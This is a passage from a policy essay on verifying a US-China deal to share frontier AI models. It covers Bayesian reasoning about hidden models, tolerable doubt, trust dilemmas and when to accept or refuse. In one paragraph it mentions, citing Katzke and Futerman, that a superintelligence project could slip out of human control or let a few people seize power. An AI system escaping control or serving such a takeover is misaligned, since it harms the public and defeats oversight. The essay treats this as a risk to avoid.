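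Published AI research offers little to replace the invented rates with. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance and orders them by what it calls an informal assessment of costs and benefits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and estimates that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. The size of the smallest hidden site that could be found depends on what intelligence agencies can do, which is hard to judge from public information. A recipient would do better to use a range of rates. If each check catches between 30% and 80% of withheld models, three independent clean results leave the recipient's belief that a model is being withheld between 15% and 0.4%.

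### How much doubt is tolerable

Whether 3% is low enough depends on what the recipient would lose by being wrong. Let B be what it gains from an honest deal, compared with refusing, and H the harm it suffers if it signs and the sharer is withholding a model. Signing is worthwhile when the belief is below

B / (B + H)

H covers only the harm that signing adds. A sharer with a secret model has it whether or not the recipient signs, but a recipient that has closed its own programme can do less about it. With B at 10 and some made-up harms, the limits are:

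| Recipient's own programme | Withheld lead | Added harm (H) | Tolerable belief | Independent clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | Small | 5 | 67% | None |
| Gives it up | Small | 30 | 25% | One |
| Keeps it | Decisive | 90 | 10% | Two |
| Gives it up | Decisive | 990 | 1% | Five |

The five clean checks would have to be independent of one another. To get from a 30% to a 1% probability that a better model is being withheld, the recipient needs checks that together would miss only about 2% of possible withheld models. A finished model may need only eight chips to run, which would make it hard to find, and no combination of proposed methods comes close to that detection rate. A recipient that thinks a decisive lead is likely shouldn't close its programme on the basis of inspections.

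Checks that leave the recipient in doubt may still deter the sharer from cheating. In one of Huber's examples, inspectors examine a random tenth of the satellites in a large constellation and would recognise a warhead 90% of the time. If they find nothing, they can be only 43% sure that there are no more than five warheads in orbit. But a state that had put five there would have faced a 37% risk of discovery, which Huber thinks may be enough to deter it. In the earlier cheating calculation, where a sharer caught withholding lost 30, a 37% risk would deter a sharer that stood to gain 10 but not one that stood to gain 30. A recipient that knows the sharer faces such a risk can reasonably start with a lower estimate of the chance that it is cheating.

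Huber also points out that negotiators have to choose how large a violation to detect, how reliably, and how quickly. For AI models, they might aim to detect a lead of 5 points on Epoch's index, nine times in ten, within three months. Detecting even the smallest lead would require far more access than a sharer is likely to allow.

### Whether fear of a race makes weak evidence enough

Some researchers think that two rivals could tolerate much more doubt than this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions behind the case for racing, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous even for the leader, because its rivals might attack before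 it finished, it might lose control of the system, and the few people who controlled the system could overthrow their own government.

If so, the two states are in what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other is racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race even if it were certain that the other had stopped. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but the argument doesn't work like that.) If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

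10 × q > 2 × q + 1 × (1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. A state could be 89% sure that its rival was cheating and still do better to hold back. The exact figure means little, since it depends on payoffs chosen for illustration. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above 50%. But the general point holds, that the more dangerous the race is for both sides, the less reliable verification has to be.

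This argument doesn't carry over well to a sharing deal. Katzke and Futerman's states both refrain from building the dangerous system, whereas a sharer keeps building better models and promises to hand them over. It may cheat to stay ahead even if it is certain that the recipient has stopped building its own. Suppose an honest deal is worth 10 to the sharer and a deal in which it secretly keeps a better model is worth 12. The sharer then faces a prisoner's dilemma and will cheat unless it fears getting caught.

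Checking would also be harder, because a withheld model could be developed in the same data centres as the declared ones. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need enormous new data centres, but they concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, since military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable.

The argument is stronger if the deal also limits how powerful a model either state may build. To withhold a stronger model, the sharer would then have to build one that both governments had agreed was too dangerous, and a sharer that believed in the danger would have little wish to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes such a limit more stable because it makes it harder for a cheat to build a large lead. But it warns that the agreement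 becomes unstable if a state could break out of it and win before anyone responded.

Both governments would have to share the fear, and so far the American president doesn't seem to. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump rejected a call for a global slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who thinks that way would see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma.

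### Objections from Washington and Beijing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. Their paper, from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, which makes no sense for a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (A closing note discloses that Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that makes this argument.)

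They also expect China to cheat, arguing that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to models, and to move as fast as it can.

The phishing example is a problem for a treaty that bans military uses of AI. A promise to share the best model covers every use, so inspectors would only need to know which model is better. Chips can also be counted, and the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg favour depend on tracking them. But their objection does apply to the weights, which anyone can copy without leaving a gap in an inventory. Their doubts about Chinese compliance concern China's side of the bargain, which is to restrain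 its own programme, and give the sharer a reason to want inspections too.

Chinese writers don't trust American promises, although a Chinese recipient should find them fairly reassuring if Dodge and Hochberg are right about American courts. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump, on his way home from Beijing in May, said first that chip controls "didn't come up" and then that the subject "did come up". American rules also require chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, which has made the Chinese more worried about tampering and hidden back doors. The article says China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it sees as unstable or beyond its control.

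It calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity in talks on AI. Gorbachev applied the same kind of test when he brought up milk factories at Reykjavik. The United States did badly by that standard in November, when it tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips.

A Chinese government that accepted all this might start from a belief of 60% instead of 30%. Three independent clean results would then lower it to 10%, not 3%. The record of nuclear inspections is a little more encouraging. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures and have caught the few known serious attempts at cheating, although weaker early versions missed some. This record also leaves out undiscovered violations.

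### Accept, settle for less, ask for more or refuse

The recipient should accept the full deal if it puts the probability that the sharer is withholding a better model below the level it can tolerate, and if its checks don't share a large blind spot. Even then, the evidence becomes outdated. If an honest sharer has a 5% chance each quarter of starting to withhold a model, a 3% probability of withholding rises to about 8% after three months. The recipient should therefore accept the deal one stage at a time and repeat the checks before each new concession.

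A recipient should ask for more access when the result could change its decision. If it puts the chance of cheating at 15% and can tolerate 10%, it should ask for another independent check, because a clean result would lower the estimate to 7%. A refusal is also evidence of cheating, though weaker than an alarm, because honest sharers have secrets to protect too. If 60% of cheating sharers and 20% of honest ones would refuse, a refusal raises the estimate from 15% to 35%. Where inspectors can't get in, the recipient should record the question as open. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for states that accept only its basic inspections, and doesn't report that they have no undeclared nuclear facilities.

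Sometimes checks can't further reduce the recipient's belief that the sharer is withholding a better model, either because the remaining doubt is about places that no check can reach or because the sharer has good reasons to keep inspectors out. The recipient can then give up less and accept less in return. Suppose its belief is stuck at 15%, and it thinks that one withheld model in ten would give the sharer a decisive lead. With the harms in the table above, it can tolerate a belief of up to 7% if it gives up its own programme, or up to 43% if it keeps it. It should therefore keep the programme, perhaps under a limit on training runs, and settle for older models or help with cyber defence.

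Chinese experts already lean towards smaller deals. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the newsletter aisafetychina reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers narrow agreements on shared risks. It also quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who writes that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". The two governments would therefore have to design the checks together.

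The remaining option is to refuse. The recipient should do so if the sharer insists that the recipient close its own programme while a decisive lead is a real possibility, or if the sharer rejects both more access and a smaller deal. Once a deal is running, a confirmed violation should end it. Refusing doesn't stop the race or eliminate any withheld model, so the recipient might turn down the exchange of models but keep talking with the sharer about AI accidents.

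Both governments should agree on these triggers before the first delivery. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes that the parties to a US-China agreement decide in advance what counts as a significant breach, and that a joint secretariat request access when the evidence points to one. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. After two years of deliveries, the recipient's hospitals and ministries would depend on the sharer's models, so its officials would have strong reasons to dismiss an alarm. Dodge and Hochberg note that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to act. A rule that suspends the recipient's concessions after, say, two unexplained mismatches in a quarter would make it harder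 to do nothing.
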